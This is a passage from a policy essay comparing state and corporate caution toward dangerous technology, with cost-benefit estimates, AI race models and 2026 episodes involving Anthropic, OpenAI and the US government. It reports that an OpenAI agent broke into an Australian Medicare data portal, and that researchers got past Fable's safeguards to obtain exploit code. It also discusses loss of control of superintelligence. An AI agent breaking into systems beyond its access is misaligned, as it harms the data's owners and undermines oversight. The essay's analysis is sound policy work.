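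The government was more careful on the mainland. Its largest above-ground test in Nevada yielded 74 kilotons, about one two-hundredth of Castle Bravo's yield, but fallout from Nevada still drifted over American towns. Under a 1990 law, the government has paid more than $2.6 billion to people who became ill after exposure to fallout or after nuclear weapons work, including uranium mining. That compensation took decades, which suggests that having a vote only weakly protects people against a secret program.

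The Marshall Islands became independent in free association with the United States in 1986. The United States provided a $150 million fund, which the agreement between them described as a full settlement of all claims. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded about $2.3 billion for damage to land and about $96 million for injuries. The fund ran out long before it could pay these awards.

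| | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to land | about $2.3 billion | less than $4 million |
| Injuries | about $96 million | about $73 million |

American courts dismissed the islanders' lawsuits to collect the rest, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2010. The US government says it has spent more than $600 million in total on the affected communities, including medical care and resettlement. In 2024 Congress also approved a new aid agreement with a $700 million fund that the islands can use partly for the consequences of the tests.

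Castle Bravo also exposed the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and one of them died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million within a year, while denying any legal liability. The people of Rongelap waited ten years for their first substantial payment, of $950,000. Both groups were foreigners with no vote, but the fishermen's government was an ally that Washington badly wanted to keep, and the Japanese public was furious.

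### Costs left for later

Making nuclear weapons also left a large cleanup bill for Americans who were not alive when the work began. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government made plutonium from 1944 to 1987 and put the liquid waste into 177 underground tanks. About 56 million gallons are still there, and dozens of the tanks have probably leaked. The US Department of Energy set up a cleanup office in 1989 and has since spent more than $200 billion on Hanford and other sites. The department recently estimated its remaining environmental liabilities at more than $500 billion, or about $1,500 per American. Most of this comes from making nuclear weapons.

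Careful storage in the 1940s and 1950s would have required the managers of the weapons program to spend money and time, while most of the savings would have gone to taxpayers decades later. The government kept using poor storage for decades afterward. The program's defenders could say that winning the war and deterring the Soviet Union were worth a large cleanup bill, but that wouldn't explain why the poor storage continued for so long.

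Companies left plenty of toxic waste too. A 1980 law made them pay to clean up old dumps even if the dumping had been legal at the time, although taxpayers often covered the cost when the company no longer existed. The federal government had more legal protection. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine it for past violations of hazardous waste law, and Congress changed the law later that year to allow such fines.

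Future people can't vote, so their interests depend on the generosity of current voters, who may care about their grandchildren but also have needs of their own. Cost-benefit analysis gives future people some weight, which depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a loss shrinks in value for each year that it lies ahead. A billion dollars of damage in 100 years counts as $138 million today at a rate of 2 percent, $52 million at 3 percent and $1.2 million at 7 percent.

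Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and future generations will probably be richer. But choosing a discount rate also means choosing how much to do for those generations. The 2003 guidance for US agencies used rates of 3 and 7 percent. A 2023 revision recommended 2 percent for long-term effects, and the 2025 order sent agencies back to the 2003 rates. In a 2019 rule on power plants, the domestic cost of a ton of carbon was $8 at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Leaving out harm to foreigners had already cut the figure by a factor of about seven, and using 7 percent instead of 3 cut it by another factor of eight.

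### A catastrophe that reaches home

Defenders of state control can accept all this and still argue that advanced AI is different. A river can carry a country's pollution abroad, but an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control would also kill people in the country that caused it. Even a government that cared only about its own living citizens could therefore have reason to take very expensive precautions.

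US agencies put a money value on safety by asking how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The United States has about 340 million people. If a precaution cut the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by a tenth of a percentage point, its value to Americans would be

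340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion

That is $10,000 per person, and about half of annual federal spending. If the same catastrophe would make Anthropic worthless, the precaution would be worth $965 million to the company's owners, counting only the value of their shares. It would be worth about 3,500 times as much to the American public.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley weigh the benefits of preventing catastrophes against the cost of specific measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The measures they propose, which include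 better protective equipment, a network to detect new diseases in wastewater, and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.

They assume that these measures would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Allowing for catastrophes that don't kill everyone, this would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if the government ignored foreigners and future generations.

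The argument's main weakness is its estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk, which is a judgment that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.1 percentage points cautious and 0.5 more likely. Under their other assumptions, the measures would cost more than they are worth if they reduced risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. AI safety is also a small part of the plan, at up to $10 billion, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics.

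In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's national income in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. A purely selfish society should spend 15.8 percent of its income on safety every year, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, the society should spend nothing, because the money would achieve too little.

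The model's inputs are uncertain, so Jones ran it 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of national income, or more than $2 trillion a year for the United States. In a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was small or because spending did little to reduce it. Jones then gave some weight to future people, treating them as a group the size of the present population whose lives were each worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. The average rose to 18.4 percent. A society that ignored future people would therefore spend less than half as much, but it would still have a strong reason to spend heavily.

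Jones's model has a single decision-maker, but real countries can leave the cost to others. If Britain or China pays to make AI safer, Americans benefit too, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it pays. If we value every life at $10 million, the same reduction is worth about $82 trillion to the world's 8.2 billion people, and Americans' share of that is $3.4 trillion, or 4 percent.

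These sums show that Americans have a very large interest in preventing a global catastrophe, but not that the US government will act on it. The $3.4 trillion is an estimate of what citizens would pay for safety, whereas the treasury could lose tax revenue and the president could lose office and perhaps life. Shulman and Thornley say that politicians and regulators have little incentive to push for preventive measures, because most people don't know about the risks. The United States spent about $3 billion on defenses against biological threats in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley found that funding to prevent future pandemics had not grown much since, despite the coronavirus.

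They think voters could be persuaded to pay for more, including things that mainly help future people. If each American were willing to give $5 a year for shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilization, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. There are precedents for counting this kind of generosity. For example, the US Department of Justice has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Under this approach, how much weight the government gives to harm to foreigners and future people depends on how much its own citizens would pay to prevent it.

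The reply also doesn't cover smaller disasters that mainly harm foreigners. If an American AI system helped criminals empty bank accounts in Nigeria or shut down hospitals in Peru, few American voters would suffer, so a government that considered only domestic harm would see little loss.

### What foreigners can do to a company

Foreigners can't vote out an American company's managers either, but they can stop buying its products, and their governments can fine it or shut it out of their markets. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in yearly sales could owe $1.5 billion, even if most of those sales were outside Europe. A fine that size is enough to make a company pay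 for more testing, though it is only 0.03 percent of the damage in Ball's example. Losing access to a market of 450 million people could cost the company much more than the fine.

This pressure works only if foreigners find out what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

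Individual victims have a harder time holding foreign developers liable. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and whose law should apply. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

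Older disasters suggest that companies pay more for harming foreigners who have a powerful government. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people and caused an oil spill off the American coast. The British company BP paid about $65 billion in cleanup costs, penalties and compensation. In 1984 a gas leak from a plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. An American court sent the victims' case to India, and in 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million.

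States have sovereign immunity, a protection that neither company had. One country's courts generally can't try another state for its official acts, so foreign victims have to rely on their own government to negotiate. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. The Soviet Union paid other European countries nothing for the fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Governments can retaliate in other ways, such as with tariffs, but they may hesitate to do so against a powerful ally. If the US government took over OpenAI's work, the European Commission could no longer fine the developer for breaking EU rules, and Australia would have to take its next complaint to the US government.

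## What does treating AI as a national-security matter do to a state's caution?

National-security framing means treating a technology chiefly as a matter of rivalry with and defense against other states. Governments treat fighter jets this way, buying them mainly to keep up with other countries' jets, whereas they regulate medicines mainly to protect the people who take them.

Treating AI as a national-security matter can make a government less careful in four ways. It makes a rival's lead look like a loss, so finishing first seems more valuable. It brings secrecy, which keeps out the legislators, courts and journalists who might catch a mistake. Safety laws often exempt military and intelligence uses. Companies and agencies can also point to the rival when they want money or fewer rules, which is a form of capture. But a government that worries about its enemies may also restrict a system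 that its developer considers safe, as the Trump administration did in June 2026.

### When second place counts as a defeat

The developer with the second-best AI model can still build a large business, but a government may expect the second-best country to end up at the winner's mercy. Such a government counts a rival's success as a loss to itself, so it gains from being first even if the technology does little for its own citizens.

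Treating AI as a national-security matter raises T, the gain at rivals' expense in the decision rule. The treasury that had to pay for relief in the earlier example tolerated a 5 percent risk. If it also valued staying ahead of China at $1 trillion, it would tolerate a 33 percent risk. A company's T is limited by how much business its competitors have, but a government that fears conquest could put almost any value on avoiding it.

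People who favor racing would reply that a democracy's victory over an autocracy benefits the whole world, so some of this T is a real gain in welfare. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes two people who see AI this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

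Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much risk this reasoning can justify. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and ending humanity. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will go ahead, because holding back carries the larger risk.

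The answer depends heavily on that comparison. If the government considers Chinese dominance only a third as bad as extinction, and thinks a Chinese system would carry the same 10 percent risk, then holding back is as bad as an 8 percent chance of extinction. That is lower than the 10 percent risk of going ahead, so the government should hold back.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow a race

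Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger might not restrain everyone. In Tan's model, two countries each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy takes the prize, but a catastrophe harms both equally.

Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of building the system, p the probability of catastrophe and D the loss that each country would suffer. If the winner takes everything, the average results are:

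Moving first: (1 − p)V − pD − I

Being beaten: −pD

The expected loss, pD, is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Moving first is better whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose winning is worth $2 trillion, the system costs $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. The table shows what a country can expect on average.

| | Catastrophe costs each country $10 trillion | Catastrophe costs each country $100 trillion |
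|---|---|---|
| Neither country deploys | 0 | 0 |
| It moves first | −$0.6 trillion | −$18.6 trillion |
| Its rival moves first | −$2 trillion | −$20 trillion |

In both columns, moving first is $1.4 trillion better than being beaten, even though both countries would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region". With a $10 trillion loss, it includes prizes between $250 billion and $2.75 trillion. With a $100 trillion loss, its upper limit rises to about $25 trillion. A worse catastrophe therefore makes moving first a mistake for a wider range of prizes without making it less attractive.

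This is a serious problem for the argument that states are careful because they have to live with the damage. Both countries in the model bear their own losses in full, but those losses don't affect either country's decision, because holding back would not prevent them. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also waits, so the damage from a nuclear war is a reason not to start one.

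If a government thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, a larger possible catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. If it puts the risk at 10 percent for its own system and 20 percent for the rival's, a possible loss of $10 trillion adds $1 trillion to the expected value of being first, and a possible loss of $100 trillion adds $10 trillion. Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, so it is not unique to governments.

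Companies racing each other could also enter the suicide region, but a government can change the incentives of companies under its authority. Tan suggests making developers pay a deposit that they would lose if they released an uncertified system, or making the winner share its profits. If second place were worth 30 percent of the prize, the lower limit of the suicide region in the example would rise from $250 billion to $625 billion. If the two sides shared the prize equally, neither would gain from moving first. No higher authority could impose such rules on the United States and China, so they would have to agree to them.

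### What if the rival might wait?

Tan's result depends on treating the rival as certain to go ahead, so that the only alternative to moving first is being beaten. But a government might think there is some chance the rival will wait. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the numbers in the table make moving first the better choice only when the rival is more than 30 percent likely to go ahead. If it would cost $100 trillion, that threshold rises to 93 percent. A larger shared loss can therefore encourage restraint after all, as long as each government thinks the other might also hold back.

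A 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, reaches a similar result. If the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first, two countries can both hold back without either wanting to start racing. Tan replies that the model describes countries that have not yet started racing, and that the United States and China already have. The disagreement is partly about what each government believes the other will do. National-security officials have a duty to prepare for the worst, so putting them in charge will probably make a government more confident that its rival is racing.

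Katzke and Futerman make a more ambitious argument against racing. They accept two assumptions that its supporters make: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. From these they derive three dangers:

- **War.** A system that could stop a nuclear power from retaliating would threaten that country's survival. China or Russia might attack American data centers or chip factories before the system was finished. They might hold off if they could steal the research instead, but then the American lead would disappear.
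- **Loss of control.** To overwhelm other countries before they could catch up or interfere, the system would have to improve extremely quickly. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as others, so an American victory could end American democracy.

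*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

If these dangers are large enough, each country would rather hold back than race, as long as the other does the same. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, holding back is the better choice if the other country is more than 11 percent likely to hold back too. An agreement could therefore work without perfect inspections, and Katzke and Futerman think the enormous data centers needed for superintelligence would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that cheating would become easier if developers needed less computing power or could spread the work over many sites.

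*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments concern what is good for a country, and a leader may want something else. A president who would control the winning system might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear. If that president valued winning alone at 11 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did.

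### Secrets and exemptions

Secrecy makes it harder for voters and courts to hold a government responsible for an accident. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge, saying the plane had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment but showed that the plane lacked heat shields that might have prevented the engine fire. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force could have had honest reasons for secrecy, since details of the plane itself might have helped an enemy.

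A government can hide its own mistakes with the same powers it uses to hide weapons from enemies. Companies keep plenty of secrets too, but they have no comparable power to keep an accident report from a judge. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing country to build superintelligence quickly, secretly and without asking the public. Its leader might then accept more risk, like the president in the earlier example who could hide half of all failures.

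Some AI laws also exempt national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defense and does not require countries to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

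European governments had a legal reason for this, because the EU's treaties leave responsibility for national security with each member country. Uses of AI that are exempt from one law can still be subject to other rules. In 2024 the Biden administration issued separate restrictions on military and intelligence uses of AI, including a ban on removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. But a government can usually change its internal rules more easily than a law, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out whether officials are following those rules.

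Because of the exemptions, moving AI development into a defense ministry could reduce the number of safety laws that apply to it. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies has to follow the EU's rules because the system is not exclusively military, but a ministry that builds a similar system only for its own armed forces doesn't have to.

### Using the rival to get something

In June 1961, US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. After new satellite photographs, the official American estimate in September was between 10 and 25. The true number was four. The Air Force's analysts may have sincerely believed their estimate, but the Air Force stood to gain from it because it would have operated many of the missiles built to close the supposed gap.

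AI companies can also cite competition with China when they ask for fewer legal restrictions. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and protect their right to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that America could lose its lead to China if only Chinese developers could use such material freely. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave a race with adversaries as one reason.

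Chinese developers are only some months behind the leading American ones, so a request that benefits an American company might also help the country, and citing China to justify it is not proof of capture. A useful check is whether granting the request would help the United States compete with China. A faster permit for a power plant might help, but it is harder to see how China gains much from a state law that makes American developers publish their safety plans.

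Companies also cite the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that withholding chips preserves the American lead. Both say their policy would make the United States more secure. Each man's policy would also help his own company, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

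### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who would use it for defense. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against being used to find or exploit such flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so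 it turned both models off for everyone. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, as Reuters reported in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

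Anthropic replied that the danger was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not restrict. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

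Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials had to decide quickly whether a weakness in a very capable model's safeguards might lead to worse ones. A cautious regulator might well keep a product off the market while it finds out. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought that public information about the models' abilities gave the finding of a military risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

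Export laws traditionally control the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the government had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also notes that the rule cited in the order concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. A customer sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

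The government had not published or explained the order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. Two days later, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. A government following a published safety law would normally have to answer these questions before acting. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe systems, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

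On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and public agencies, Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) adds that, the same day, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave officials the details of the few partners who could use it. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

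Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, share information about misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result an "uneasy truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

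The order was meant to protect Americans from foreigners. As written, it would have left Americans free to misuse Fable, and only Anthropic's decision to shut the models down for everyone prevented that. The partial release then let American organizations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software before most foreign ones could. But the new filter applied to every user, so it protected people in every country. If other available models could do the same things, though, the filter prevented little harm.

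The episode is nevertheless good evidence that a state can stop a release that a company considers safe. The lost sales were Anthropic's, so officials had less to lose from stopping the release, and their b in the decision rule was small.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic wanted more caution than the government. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The government refused any restrictions, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or use for spying, and it can shut a company out of defense work. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to change the designation, according to Fortune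 (2026).

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A general who relies on a model in wartime would not want its maker to be able to limit what it does. Elected governments can also reasonably object to a company setting conditions on national defense, since voters can't remove the company's managers. Anthropic's supporters could answer that any supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without punishing the company.

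Courts reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, which were made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

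The designation reduced the military's risk of depending on a supplier that might refuse its orders. It did not protect people whom the military might watch or attack by mistake, though Anthropic's conditions would have given them some protection. The government penalized Anthropic for restricting its models too much, then ordered it to restrict them more. These decisions are consistent if the government wanted to keep powerful AI available to its own forces and away from its enemies'. They are hard to explain as a general preference for either caution or risk.

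### An intelligence chief in charge

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, 2026. Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On that view, how cautious the country can be depends partly on how close China is.

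Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president on threats. It can find out what Chinese developers are building and who is trying to steal American models, which both matter for safety, but it does not license AI systems or inspect the companies that make them, and much of its work is secret. An intelligence chief is a natural choice to lead a task force concerned mainly with foreign threats. If the task force's main purpose were to prevent accidents in American laboratories, a regulator with technical staff and the power to stop a release would be a better choice.

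### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics of codes that protect bank accounts, medical records and military messages. A small team that coordinated with the agency would do any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

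The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

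The agency's request could be sensible caution. Publishing a way to break a widely used code before anyone has a replacement would help thieves and spies. Secrecy has also helped the public before. When IBM was designing a national encryption standard in the 1970s, its researchers discovered a powerful method of attack that the NSA already knew about. IBM designed the standard to resist the method and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Outside researchers first published it around 1990.

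But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can also benefit from leaving a flaw unfixed. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. A month later, a group of hackers published the tool. In May, other attackers used it to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. American intelligence benefited while the flaw was secret, but much of the later damage fell on foreigners.

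A pause in cryptography research would delay the spread of knowledge about how to break today's codes. The delay would reduce the public's risk if the agency used it to help replace those codes, but would mainly help American intelligence if the agency used it to read other countries' messages.

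## Have governments run dangerous technology more safely than companies?

If bearing more of the damage made states more careful, publicly run facilities should break safety rules less often than private ones doing the same work. American power plants, hospitals and water utilities allow a fair test, because governments own some and companies own others, and the same federal laws apply to both.

### Public and private owners under the same rules

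*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well public and private owners obeyed two of these laws. It used Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 on more than 4,200 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. The comparison controlled for size, past violations, state, year and the surrounding county's economic circumstances.

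Public owners did worse on all four measures.

| Violation | Excess at public facilities | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% | about 1 percentage point |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% | about 1 percentage point |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% | 0.02 per utility per year |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% | 0.18 per utility per year |

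These gaps are modest, since only about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year. The clean-air gap was also no longer statistically clear when Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of facility in the federal records. The failures to test and report are probably the most informative result, because a utility's staff control whether they take samples on time, whereas a polluted river can cause a health violation.

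Regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital for breaking clean-air rules than a private one. Public violators also seemed slightly less likely to face other penalties, but those differences could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both patterns to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians and voters to accept higher bills. A public agency also risks less by breaking the rules, because it has no shareholders to lose and may have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for example, lost a court case over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then won an exemption from Congress. A regulator that fines a public agency takes money from the people it is supposed to protect, and it can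 seldom threaten to close the agency.

The results are some evidence against Serkin's view that local governments respond to costs much as companies do. Cities, counties and other local bodies owned most of the water utilities, though many were larger than the small towns Serkin had in mind. The people who drink the water also vote in local elections, so very little of the harm falls on outsiders. But those voters apparently notice a higher water bill more readily than a missed test.

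Public owners may also have harder jobs. A city can't stop supplying water to a poor neighborhood that has old pipes, and it may end up owning a utility that no company wants. The study adjusted for local poverty but only roughly for the age of water systems, and not at all for the age of power plants. But the true gap is wider than the measured one if states underreport violations by public water utilities more than those by private ones. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against reading the study as a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability, and suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

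### Reactors that had to earn their keep

Critics of private ownership worry that companies will cut corners on safety to raise profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this on American nuclear reactors. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold and unsold reactors over the same years, so that industry-wide improvements would not distort the result.

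Safety seemed to improve at the reactors that changed owners. They had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output also rose substantially, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

Hausman suggests that both improvements had the same cause. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money every day it stands idle, and a safety problem can shut it for months. A utility that could recover its costs from customers stood to lose less from a shutdown.

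In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller and less certain effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is still in dispute, but neither side found that the sales had made reactors more dangerous.

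The sellers were utilities whose prices regulators set, and private shareholders already owned many of them, so the sales don't compare state with private ownership. The sales changed how much an owner's income depended on keeping the reactor running, while the same federal agency supervised safety before and after. Hausman thinks the result depends on that agency's power to close an unsafe plant. Without that power, limited liability would leave owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and the owner of a plant that was about to close anyway might skip repairs.

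Some separate evidence suggests that strict regulators help. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors that had longer reviews before receiving an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events. The correlation held after controlling for many other differences between reactors, but it doesn't prove that longer reviews made them safer.

Counting small events is an imperfect way to measure the risk of a large one, partly because a plant with a high count may just report more of its events than other plants do. Bizet (2017) found that monitoring by local bodies made French nuclear stations follow reporting rules more closely but did not affect how much care they took over safety.

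### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the US government, had to consider a risk of human extinction. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists were working on bomb designs in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air and keep the reaction going, a single test could burn the whole atmosphere.

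Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, made a first calculation. He recalled in a 1991 interview that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" (Horgan 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). At Los Alamos, Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

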